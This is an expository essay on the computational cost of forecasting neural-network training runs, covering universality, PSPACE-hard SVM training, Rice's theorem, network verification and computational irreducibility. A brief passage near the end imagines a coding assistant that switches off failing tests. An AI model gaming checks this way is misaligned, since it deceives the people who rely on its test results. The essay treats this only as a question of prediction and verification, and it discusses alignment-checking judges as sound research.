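In the lower bound, *T* is the running time of the interpreter. The training run takes more computation because the network evaluates its whole circuit on every example. This includes the part that runs the stored program, which isn't needed until the test input arrives.

How much more depends on the circuit. Abbe and Sandon cite a result that a network of size about *T*² can express anything a computer works out in *T* steps. More efficient translations use about *T* log *T* gates. The table assumes that the interpreter stores 1,000 examples and takes a billion steps. It leaves out constant factors, including the vast filler memory in Abbe and Sandon's construction.

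| | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for an always-right forecast | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Running the interpreter on the data | 10⁹ |
| Training the network, with *T* log *T* gates | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Training the network, with size *T*² | 10²¹ |

Anyone who knows that the network emulates the interpreter can leave the network alone and run the interpreter on the same data. With the economical circuit, this takes about a thirty-thousandth of the work of training, so it is a shortcut by any reasonable standard. The hierarchy theorem implies that no method improves on it by much more than another factor of 30. It doesn't imply that the training run is the cheapest way to the answer. A forecaster that merely reads through the list of weights has already taken more steps than the lower bound requires. (Someone who has the weights but doesn't know which learner they emulate would first have to find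 out, which could be expensive.)

A more efficient design narrows the gap. The interpreter stores the program first, then runs a small part of it after each further example, keeping its intermediate results in memory. The network then needs a much smaller circuit, and each training step contributes to the computation. The computation needed for training falls to a constant times *T* times some power of log *T*. So step 3 of the argument is true for some training runs in the loose sense common in complexity theory, which ignores constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors still matter to anyone paying for computing, because a factor of 30 squared, or 900, is the difference between a three-month run and an afternoon's work.

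People lose this distinction when they use "the computation" to mean both the interpreter's run and the network's training. No forecast can be much faster than the interpreter, but a forecast can be 30,000 times faster than the network's training. To avoid the confusion, it helps to check which process's running time appears in the bound. If it is the running time of a learner that somebody wrote down before the network existed, running that learner is already a shortcut.

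### Counting operations for parity on 100 bits

The parity network illustrates the difference because it emulates an ordinary equation solver. Suppose it trains until it has stored 100 independent examples, which takes about 200 examples in all.

Gaussian elimination solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. For each unknown, the solver adds one equation to as many as 99 others, and each equation has 101 bits, including its label. That is at most about a million single-bit additions, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

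The network stores its examples unsolved, so it has to repeat a similar elimination for each new input, and its circuit needs gates for the whole elimination. Each bit addition takes five gates: one AND gate to control whether the bits are added, and four gates to add them with 1 + 1 = 0. These five gates have 13 weights in total, including the connections from a constant unit, so the circuit has about 13 million weights. A forward pass takes one multiplication per weight and a backward pass takes about two, for a total of about 39 million operations per example, or about 8 billion for the whole run.

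So training takes about 8,000 times as many operations as one elimination. This is an underestimate, because it leaves out the search for a suitable equation at each stage, as well as the memory and its filler. A better design would keep the stored equations partly solved. This would cut training to a few hundred million operations, which is still hundreds of times as many as elimination takes.

The forecaster doesn't need to know which examples the network stored or how its random guesses turned out, because any 100 independent examples lead to the same secret set. Once the forecaster has that set, each forecast takes at most 99 bit additions. The trained network uses 13 million multiplications to answer the same question, so in this case forecasting the model's answers takes less computation than running the model.

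A forecaster who already knows the hidden function doesn't need the elimination, and this holds for other learners too. If the emulated learner is right 90% of the time, the forecast "the network will give the correct answer" comes true about 90% of the time and requires no simulation. But it never predicts a mistake, and the inputs where the network fails are often the ones that someone wants to know about in advance. Someone who is training a network because they don't know the correct answers can't use this forecast either.

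### Forecasts that are usually right, and forecasts of one run

The contrarian only rules out forecasters that are right every time. Suppose its text is 10,000 bits long and fills the inputs of 100 examples. The forecaster is wrong about every test input when the data contain this text. But random inputs would match the text with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the forecaster could still be right about nearly everything else.

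A more elaborate learner can spread a forecaster's errors across the test inputs. It divides the possible inputs into blocks of 1,000. To answer an input, it runs a list of fast programs on the training data and every input in the same block. It then picks answers for the block so that no program on the list gets much more than half of them right. Such answers exist, since coin tosses would usually produce them, and the learner can find them by a methodical calculation. If the list slowly grows with *n*, it eventually includes every fast program, so any forecaster sufficiently faster than the learner ends up doing little better than chance.

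By universality, SGD on some network emulates that learner too. So for some families of training runs, even a forecast that is right 60% of the time requires a lot of computation, but these runs come from a learner designed to be hard to forecast. The theorems don't rule out a method that needs little computation and works on every language model anyone has trained, but fails on these runs.

The word "families" is essential here because a trivial program can forecast any single run. With one network, one list of examples and one test input, the answer is either 0 or 1, so a program that only prints 0 or one that only prints 1 will be right. For a thousand test inputs, a table of a thousand stored answers does the same job. Perhaps nobody can tell which table is right without training the network, but the lower bound is about which programs exist, not whether anyone can identify them. It also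 gives no guarantee below some unspecified size of *n*.

The hierarchy theorem gets around this by requiring one program to handle infinitely many cases of growing size, which no stored table can do. A company about to train one coding assistant therefore can't use the theorem to conclude that no forecast of that particular run takes little computation. Anyone applying the theorem has to claim instead that no single method, fixed in advance, works with little computation for some whole family of runs. They also have to say which family they mean and why the coding assistant belongs to it.

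## Using training data as a computer program

The parity network and the interpreter's network both have to be specially wired for their tasks. In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019) instead designed the training data and used an ordinary model, a linear classifier whose weights all start at zero. Training repeatedly goes through the same list of examples in the same order. They proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the first weight ever becomes positive.

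PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as the problem of deciding which player can force a win in chess generalised to boards of any size. An efficient method for a PSPACE-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem in the class.

The objection that nobody builds networks like Abbe and Sandon's may count against the emulation theorem, but it doesn't apply to this result. Here it matters who chose the data and how long training lasts.

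### Flipping a bit with two examples

The classifier is a soft-margin support vector machine (SVM). It computes the weighted sum *w·x* and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Its loss is max(0, 1 − *y*(*w·x*)), where *y* is the correct label, so the loss is zero once the answer is right by a margin of at least 1. With a step size of 1, each example changes the weights like this:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} w + yx & \text{if } y(w \cdot x) < 1 \\ w & \text{if } y(w \cdot x) > 1 \end{cases}$$

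The cut-off at 1 works like an "if" in a program, because whether an example changes a weight depends on what the weight was before.

A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false, and 0 for a bit the computation hasn't reached yet. Two training examples are enough to negate a bit. The first has *x* = 4 and *y* = 1, and the second has *x* = −2 and *y* = 1.

- If the weight is −1, the first product is −4. That is below 1, so the weight becomes −1 + 4 = 3. The second product is −6, and the weight becomes 3 − 2 = 1.
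- If the weight is +1, the first product is 4, so nothing changes. The second product is −2, and the weight becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

No single weight classifies both examples correctly, since a positive weight fails on the second and a negative weight fails on the first. This contradiction keeps the weight moving. On data that some setting of the weights classifies perfectly, this simple SVM eventually stops updating, which ends any computation.

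### From one gate to a circuit that runs repeatedly

Copying a bit takes five examples. The first has −4 at the position of the source weight, 2 at the position of the target weight, and label 1. If the source is −1, the product is 4 and the weights don't change. If the source is +1, the product is −4, and the two weights become −3 and 2. The target now depends on the source, and the other four examples (two of which are the NOT pair) bring both weights back to matching values of +1 or −1.

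The remaining gate is NAND, which returns false if both inputs are true and true otherwise. Engineers can build any circuit from NAND gates alone. In the table, the first two weights hold the inputs, the third receives the result, and all labels are 1.

| Training examples | Both inputs false | One input true | Both inputs true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| (0, 0, −1) | −1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
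| (−2, −2, −2) | no change | no change | −1, −1, −3 |
| Two pairs that reset the inputs to 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −3 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, −1 |

The third row performs the logical operation. The three weights add up to −3, −1 or 1, and only a sum of 1 puts the product below the cut-off. Since the gate erases its inputs, the designer copies them first, which brings the total to 17 examples per gate. Each example has at most three nonzero entries, so it leaves the other weights unchanged.

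One pass through the data evaluates the whole circuit, gate by gate. Further examples then set the first weight to +1 if the output matches a chosen target string, copy the output back to the input weights, and erase the gates, so the next pass applies the circuit to its own previous output. Deciding whether a circuit that starts from all-false and keeps processing its own output ever produces a given string is a known PSPACE-complete problem, so predicting whether the SVM's first weight is ever set to +1 is at least as hard.

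The examples for all the parts add up to 13*n* + 19*m* + 4 for a circuit with *n* inputs and *m* gates. Suppose the circuit is a 100-bit counter that adds one on every pass, and the target is a string of a hundred 1s. About 700 gates are enough, so the data set has about 15,000 examples and the SVM has about 800 weights. The first weight becomes positive on pass 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. At a billion passes per second, reaching that pass would take 40 trillion years.

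A very long run can be easy to forecast. We could forecast this one because we know that the circuit is a counter. The theorem is about methods that must handle every circuit, including ones whose output nobody knows how to forecast.

Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the construction to two ordinary models. One is a single ReLU unit (which replaces negative totals with zero) trained on squared error, and the other is a network with one hidden ReLU unit and one output weight. The training data look unlike anything people would collect. For the single unit, the NOT pair is *x* = 1 with label −2, then *x* = −½ with label −1½. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so it cannot match these labels. In the two-layer version, negating one bit takes 14 examples, and some weights reach 227,320 along the way.

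### How long the run is, and how fine the detail

PSPACE-hardness is about how the time needed for a forecast grows with the size of the data set, not with the length of the training run. If P and PSPACE differ, no method can answer the question for every data set in polynomial time. Unlike the argument with the contrarian program, this bound depends on the unproven conjecture that they do differ. It also doesn't rule out large shortcuts, because the run may itself take exponentially many passes. For a run of 10³⁰ passes, a method that took 10¹⁵ steps would be an enormous shortcut and still be consistent with the theorem. If the number of passes is polynomial, running the training is itself an efficient method, and the PSPACE-hardness no longer applies.

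For a single pass, the Chatziafratis construction gives P-completeness, so adding processors probably can't make a forecast very fast. It also gives only P-completeness when the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, a common schedule, because gadgets built for one step size don't work on the next pass. A forecast of the single pass can't save much total work either. Each update involves at most three numbers, so just reading the examples takes about as much work as the training run.

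The order of the examples matters too. The theorem covers SGD that goes through the data in the same order on every pass. Many training programs reshuffle the data before each pass, which would execute the gates in the wrong order.

The weights that are hard to forecast are also small when the step size is small. For a step size η other than 1, the designer multiplies all the inputs by 1/√η, and the bits become ±√η. At η = 0.0001, true is 0.01 and false is −0.01, and every weight in the basic construction stays between −0.04 and 0.04. Predicting zero for every weight is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and it doesn't require looking at the data. The small differences in the weights still determine the model's answers on inputs as large as the training examples, which are now 100 times bigger, but they barely affect its answers on inputs of ordinary size.

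Chatziafratis and colleagues make a related point about the version with a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. They say the weights in this version come close to the single best setting for the data set, which standard methods find efficiently. Only the fine movement around that point remains hard to predict.

But a designer can also make a fairly coarse quantity hard to forecast by making it depend on a single bit. For example, a small change to one gadget makes a weight large when the target string appears. Deciding whether the overall size of the weights ever exceeds some threshold is then PSPACE-hard.

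### Why squared error on a linear model allows a shortcut

The construction fails for linear models trained on squared error, and the reason it fails also provides a way to forecast them. Take the unit with two weights that trained on inputs (1, 2) with answer 1 and inputs (1, 0) with answer 0, at a step size of 0.05. One pass through both examples always has this effect:

$$\begin{aligned} w_1 &\to 0.81\,w_1 - 0.18\,w_2 + 0.09 \\ w_2 &\to -0.2\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 + 0.2 \end{aligned}$$

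This gives the same weights as doing the two updates separately, and there is no "if" in it. The new weights are fixed multiples of the old ones plus a constant, which makes the update an *affine map*. Applying one affine map after another gives a third, so two passes also reduce to a single formula:

$$\begin{aligned} w_1 &\to 0.6921\,w_1 - 0.2538\,w_2 + 0.1269 \\ w_2 &\to -0.282\,w_1 + 0.396\,w_2 + 0.302 \end{aligned}$$

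Combining this formula with itself gives the effect of four passes, then eight, and so on. After 20 rounds of this repeated squaring, we have the effect of 1,048,576 passes. We could already find where this unit ends up by solving two equations. Now we can also compute its exact weights at any point along the way, which is the kind of detail that is hard to compute for the SVM.

In general, let *T* be the number of examples and τ the number of steps. Each update is a matrix, and Chatziafratis and colleagues get the weights after τ steps with about *T* + log τ matrix multiplications. This works for any loss that is quadratic in the weights. (The numbers gain digits with every squaring, so in practice one has to round them.)

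An affine map can't compute NAND, whatever the training data. For any affine function *f* of two inputs, *f*(1, 1) + *f*(−1, −1) equals *f*(1, −1) + *f*(−1, 1). For NAND, the first sum is −1 + 1 = 0 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2.

The shortcut requires multiplying matrices, which takes about *d*³ operations by the usual method for a model with *d* weights, while one ordinary update of a linear model takes about *d*. With 1,000 weights, the plain version of the shortcut is faster than ordinary training only after about a million passes. It does save time on very long runs over a fixed data set, which is the regime where the SVM is PSPACE-hard. The shortcut doesn't work for networks with hidden ReLU units, even with squared error, because their loss isn't quadratic in the weights.

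### Other learning rules that can compute

*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) returned to designing the network. It starts with a network and any Turing machine that computes good weights for it and then halts. Welper adds fewer than 12 layers to the network, and training the enlarged network produces the same weights. Each step of gradient descent carries out one step of the machine, and training takes one extra step at the end. The training is full-batch, but the gradients are exact, so it avoids the noise that defeats full-batch descent on parities.

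In the first of two constructions, the loss falls at every step, as one would expect from gradient descent. But to assign the loss values, the designer has to run the machine from every possible state and record how long it takes to halt, which means working out the network's behavior before building it. The second network is of a reasonable size and needs no such preparation, but its loss can rise during training. Both use a variant of gradient descent that jumps between the corners of a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), along with operations that block the gradient in chosen places. Welper says the construction is not meant for practical use.

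*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves a stronger-sounding result in game theory. For some games, replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine. Replicator dynamics is a rule by which players gradually shift probability towards actions that earn more than average. Whether play ever reaches a given region, such as the area close to an equilibrium, is therefore undecidable, meaning that no program, however slow, answers correctly in every case.

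This result is stronger than PSPACE-hardness, but it depends on continuous time and arithmetic with unlimited precision. For multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version that a computer would run, Andrade and colleagues could simulate only machines with a time limit set in advance, and they left the case without a limit open. A training run with rounded weights has finitely many possible states, so with a fixed rule and a fixed data order it must eventually repeat itself, and a program with enough time can always determine what it will reach. The games are also huge. The proven upper bound on the number of actions needed is about 10¹⁷, though Andrade and colleagues think it is far from tight. The shortcut for quadratic losses doesn't apply here, even though the payoffs are quadratic, because replicator dynamics multiply each probability by a quantity that depends on all the others, so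 the update isn't affine.

The most recent of these results also depends on precision. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) asked how hard it is to find the sign of one slope in a gradient, which determines whether SGD raises or lowers a particular weight. If the activation function is a polynomial, such as squaring, and the arithmetic is exact, there is probably no efficient method. This assumes a conjecture from algebra and that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm. Exact numbers can become extremely long. For example, squaring 3 a hundred times, once per layer, gives a number with about 6 × 10²⁹ digits. Keeping the values small doesn't help, because the long strings of digits then come after the decimal point.

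For ReLU networks, or if the computer rounds each unit's output to a moderate number of digits, computing the same gradient takes only polynomial time. Where the sign is hard to find, training is hard too, because the next update depends on the sign. Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem thus identifies cases in which exact training is itself infeasible, and gives no reason to think that forecasting takes as much work as training.

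### Mistaking hard optimisation for hard forecasting

People who argue that training is unpredictable often cite a different group of theorems, about how hard it is to find the best weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can classify a set of examples correctly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that it is a worst-case result, which doesn't make every practical case hard.

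*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) showed that the general training problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect such problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. The proof used specially chosen networks, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem is just as hard for standard networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units.

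All three theorems concern whether good weights *exist*. A forecaster wants to know which weights a particular run will produce, and either problem can be easy when the other is hard. For the SVM, finding the best weights is easy, but forecasting the details of the run is PSPACE-hard. Conversely, Bertschinger and colleagues construct data sets that only irrational weights can fit exactly. A computer that stores weights as finite-precision numbers can't represent those weights, so we can forecast with certainty that SGD will not find an exact fit, even though the existence problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

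Two other results are easy to misread in the same way. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) is about how hard it is to find *any* point where gradient descent could stop, which need not be the point that a given run reaches. Its hard cases also need a loss whose slope can change exponentially fast. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, in polynomially many steps, gradient descent can't learn every function that a modest ReLU network can represent. The hard functions are again parities, and most functions could still be easy to learn. The theorem is about failing to learn, and someone who knows that a run will fail on a parity can predict that its accuracy will be close to 50%.

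A problem's inputs show whether a theorem about it concerns finding good weights or forecasting a training run. If the inputs are only a network, some data and a target error, the theorem is about finding good weights. A theorem about forecasting must also fix the starting weights, the step size and the order of the examples, since without them there is no particular run to forecast.

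## Testing the comparison with Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

The lower bounds that follow from universality leave forecasts possible but show that some training runs take a lot of computing to forecast. Two ideas from outside learning theory seem to support a stronger conclusion, and writers on AI cite both as reasons to doubt that anyone can predict a trained model. Rice's theorem is about questions that no program can answer, however long it runs. Computational irreducibility, which Stephen Wolfram put forward in the 1980s, is about processes whose outcome nobody can learn without following every step. Rice's theorem adds very little to the bounds for networks on real computers. Irreducibility would add something if anyone could prove it for training, but in 2023 it was still unproved even for some of the simplest systems that seem to have it.

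### What Rice's theorem requires

Rice's theorem concerns *behavioural* properties of programs. A property is behavioural if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Outputting the word *delete* for some input is a behavioural property, unlike being more than 100 lines long. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

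The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program A and every input, whether A eventually stops on that input. If a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs *delete*, it could be used to solve this problem. Someone could write a program B that runs A on the chosen input, discards the result and then outputs *delete*. B would output *delete* if A stops, and nothing if A runs forever, so checking B would reveal whether A stops. Since Turing showed that this is impossible, the checker can't exist. The same argument works for other behavioural properties, with a different last line in B.

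The proof relies on three conditions, and a trained network need not meet any of them:

| The proof needs | A network that runs once | A network in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| A checker that handles every program | A checker for networks of one design may be enough | The same |
| Programs that may run forever | Stops after a fixed number of operations | May run forever if nobody sets a limit |
| A checker that always answers and is never wrong | "Unknown" may be an acceptable answer | The same |

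Rice's theorem also requires the property to be behavioural. Whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input depends on how it works as well as on what it outputs, and running the program for 1,000 steps settles the question. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) responds to a 2021 argument that humans can't in general ensure control over intelligent machines, because doing so would solve the halting problem. It concludes that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible.

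### Checking a network that always stops

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) applied Rice's theorem to AI alignment and then proposed a way around the undecidability it implies. They assume that someone has written a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and either approves or rejects the output. A model counts as aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. This is a property of the model's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide it for every possible AI.

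But an ordinary network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, and then stops. If its input has *L* bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and show each output to the judge. Melo and colleagues describe the question as decidable but intractable, which is fair. A computer that tries a million inputs a second finishes in 18 minutes if the inputs have 30 bits, but needs about 585,000 years if they have 64. A language model that reads prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts.

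They prefer to let the judge screen each output while the model is in use, and to replace any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge approves. This needs no forecast. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining a judge.

Probably no method that works for all networks is much better than trying every input, because deciding whether any input from an allowed range leads to an output in a forbidden range is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024, *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*).

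A network can be this hard to check because it can contain a logic puzzle. Let each input be 1 for true or 0 for false, and take the condition "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails, which happens only for the inputs 0, 1, 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. A network with 200 such units on 50 inputs can add up their outputs, so that its own output is the number of failed conditions. Anyone who can tell whether this output is ever 0 can tell whether the puzzle has a solution, and solving puzzles of this type is a standard NP-complete problem. (Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 isn't essential. Between 0 and 1, the distance |*x* − ½| reaches ½ only at the two ends, and two ReLU units can compute it, so the network can check for fractions itself.)

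*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results of this kind, including a theorem by Bergsträßer and colleagues about a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind language models. They proved that verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so the theorem rules out an efficient checker. An NP-completeness result would rule one out only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven. The difficulty beyond NP must come from inputs of unlimited length. With a moderate limit on length, the problem would be in NP, because anyone could confirm a bad input by running the network on it.

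All of these are worst-case results. They don't rule out a method that can check a particular image classifier but can't solve every logic puzzle.

### When undecidability returns

Some questions about a network are undecidable if its output becomes its next input, its numbers can grow without limit, and the number of passes is unlimited. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this with a network that simulates a two-counter machine. This simple computer stores two whole numbers and the current line of its program. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. These instructions are enough to run any program, so the halting problem for such machines is undecidable. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and each pass through it executes one line.

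The network has to recognise which line it is on. If *p* is the current line number, three ReLU units can test for line 4:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p-3) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p-4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(p-5)$$

This gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 at *p* = 4, 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 at *p* = 5, and 0 at every other whole number.

Suppose line 0 of the program adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is 0, and line 2 is the stop line. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the line number and the two counters become (1, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (1, 2, 0), and so on. The network never reaches the stop line. We can tell that from this program, but no method can determine for every program whether the network will reach the stop line.

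On a real computer, the first counter would eventually run out of digits. With 64 bits for each of the three numbers, there are 2¹⁹² possible states, so the network must either stop or repeat a state within that many passes. This makes the question decidable again in principle, though not in practice.

Language models also run in a loop, adding each token they produce to the next input until they produce one that marks the end of the text. In their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues point out that developers cap the number of tokens, which guarantees that the model stops. An agent program that keeps calling the model may still run forever unless the whole agent is capped. They want the cap to keep checking tractable, and mention 2⁸⁰ steps as a suitable scale. That is an optimistic limit for tractable checking, since running 2⁸⁰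 steps at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

### What a program does, and which program training will produce

Rice's theorem concerns whether an algorithm can determine how a given program behaves, whereas a forecast of training concerns a network that doesn't exist yet. The comparison tends to make these two questions easy to confuse, although a company would use the answers differently.

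Before the three-month run, the company with the coding assistant wants to know whether training will produce a model that switches off failing tests. If nobody can predict this, the company has to pay for the run to find out. After the run, it has the weights and wants to know whether this particular model switches off failing tests. If nobody can tell, it has to release a model it can't vouch for or write off the run. A perfect checker for finished models would solve the second problem but not the first.

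Rice's theorem does not apply even if we treat the training script and the finished model as a single program, because the theorem requires programs that may run forever, and training on a fixed list of examples always stops. Even a script that trains "until the error is below 1%" must eventually stop or repeat itself if the weights are rounded and the data order is fixed.

The usual mistake is to infer "no method works for this model" from "no method works for every program". A reader can spot it by asking what input the impossible method would take. If the answer is "an arbitrary program" or "an arbitrary AI", the theorem doesn't apply to one company's model, or even to all models of one design. Melo and colleagues stress that "arbitrary" is the key word in their result. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a more recent work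 that uses Rice's theorem, reproduces the standard proof, in which the checker also has to handle every program.

### Analysers that may answer "unknown"

Despite Rice's theorem, software engineers have for decades proved properties of programs by accepting checkers that don't always give an answer.

One method is to track ranges instead of exact values. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 10. Then *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 11, and dividing by it is safe. For *x* − *x* + 1, a simple analyser treats the two *x*'s as unrelated. It computes that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10, so the total lies between −9 and 11, and it warns of a possible division by zero. The true value is always 1, so the warning is a false alarm. The analyser never approves a program that divides by zero, because the true value always lies inside the computed range.

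Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, applies much more refined versions of this method to C programs. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, it proved in November 2003 that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, a program of 132,000 lines, has no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. In *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, Monniaux reports that the analysis took 1 hour for 70,000 lines of flight-control code and 10½ hours for a more complex program of 380,000 lines, with no false alarms in either. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) also mentions analyses with no false alarms for Airbus control software of up to a million lines.

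These results also answer an objection from Melo and colleagues, who accept that real computers have finite memory but argue that checking one would take a much larger computer. That is true of a checker that goes through every possible state. Astrée checked the flight software without doing so, on a PC that could never have gone through them all.

Astrée's developers achieved this by adding new ways of describing values, including one for digital filters, until no false alarms remained on one family of programs. The property is also narrow, because a program with no run-time errors, such as overflows or divisions by zero, could still steer the aircraft wrongly.

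Range analysis also works on neural networks, layer by layer, but it is less suited to them. If two hidden units both output *x* and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but for *x* between 0 and 1, simple range analysis gives −1 to 1. Such errors can build up over many layers. Developers of an analyser can exploit the regular structure of flight software, while ordinary training does nothing to make the weights easy to analyse. Still, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a forecaster that gives no answer for the scrambling network and answers correctly for most others.

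### Computational irreducibility, informally and formally

Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, step by step. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. A rule is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to know the row after *n* steps is to work through all *n* steps. Wolfram conjectured that most rules with complex behaviour are irreducible.

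Many rules that produce intricate patterns are not computationally irreducible. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The rule produces a pattern of nested triangles from a single black cell. Simulating 1,048,576 steps takes about a trillion cell updates. But this number is a power of 2, and after any such number of steps, the row contains only two black cells, one that many places to the left of the starting cell and one that many places to the right. No such formula is apparent for rule 30, whose patterns look random.

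Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain a flaw in the informal definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Suppose a program simulates rule 30 with black and white exchanged, then inverts the last row. It never produces rule 30's actual intermediate rows, so rule 30 would count as reducible under Wolfram's wording, even though the program has saved no work.

Their stricter definition allows for such detours. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the best step-by-step simulation takes to reach state *n*. A process is irreducible if every program that computes state *n*, for every *n*, also produces a series of intermediate results from which a fixed converter can recover all the earlier states in order. The converter's time per state, *F*(*n*), must be negligible compared with an average step:

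$$F(n) = o\!\left(\frac{T(n)}{n}\right)$$

Zwirn and Delahaye prove from this that an irreducible process has no shortcut. Running the converter on each intermediate result turns any program that computes the states into a full simulation. The *n* conversions add a negligible amount to *T*(*n*), so the original program can't be substantially faster than the best simulation.

The definition is precise, but proving that anything satisfies it is hard because the proof has to cover every possible program. Zwirn and Delahaye list rules 30 and 110 only as candidates. Zwirn wrote in *Explaining Emergence* (2023) that nobody had yet given a rigorous proof for rule 110.

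Another candidate on the list, the powers of 2 written in base 10, seems not to be computationally irreducible. Reaching 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ by repeated doubling means writing out a million numbers, with about 150 billion digits in all. Repeated squaring needs only 19 squarings and 6 doublings, which is far less work with a fast multiplication method, and it skips almost all the powers in between.

### Universal systems can have easy runs

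Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, take this as proof that the rule is irreducible. Their inference resembles the argument that training is unpredictable because SGD is universal.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² *n* for all programs at once. Such a speed-up would make every program faster, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Some of the machine's runs must therefore be hard to shorten, but others can be trivial. For example, under rule 110, an all-white row stays white forever, and an all-black row turns white after one step and stays white.

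Runs that are hard to predict can also be extremely rare. For example, a computer could check whether the first 100 bits of its input are all 1s. If they are, it runs the rest of the input as a program, and otherwise it outputs 0. This computer is universal, since any program can follow the hundred 1s. Yet on a random input, the probability that it outputs anything other than 0 is at most 1 in 10³⁰.

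The emulation theorem shows that SGD has this kind of universality, with specially prepared starting weights in place of the hundred 1s. An argument that a training run has no shortcut applies equally to hard and easy runs if it doesn't depend on the starting weights or the data.

### A simpler rule for blocks of three cells

Even when there is no shortcut for predicting a system's details, its larger-scale behaviour may be easy to forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for examples in cellular automata by grouping cells into blocks, giving each block a single colour and checking whether the blocks follow a rule of their own.

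Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black either if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black.

Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. Two adjacent black cells can also come from black, white, white, black, but then the cells on either side of the pair come out white. By the same reasoning, the five must come from seven, and the seven from nine. So after three steps, a three-cell block is all black only if it and the blocks on both sides were all black before. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, taking one step for every three steps of rule 146.

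For example, suppose the starting row has 30 black cells in a row, which make ten black blocks, with white on both sides. After three steps there are eight black blocks, then six, four and two, and after 15 steps there are none. Rule 128 leaves out the finer pattern that rule 146 produces outside these blocks. We can also easily answer some questions about the distant future. Three adjacent black cells can exist after a million steps only if the starting row has an unbroken run of at least 2,000,003 black cells.

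This forecast is exact but often not very informative. In a random starting row, nine given cells are all black only once in 512 times, so almost every block is white after three steps. The forecast for rule 110 is even less informative. That rule never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so the pattern is certain to be absent after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the resulting large-scale behaviour trivial.

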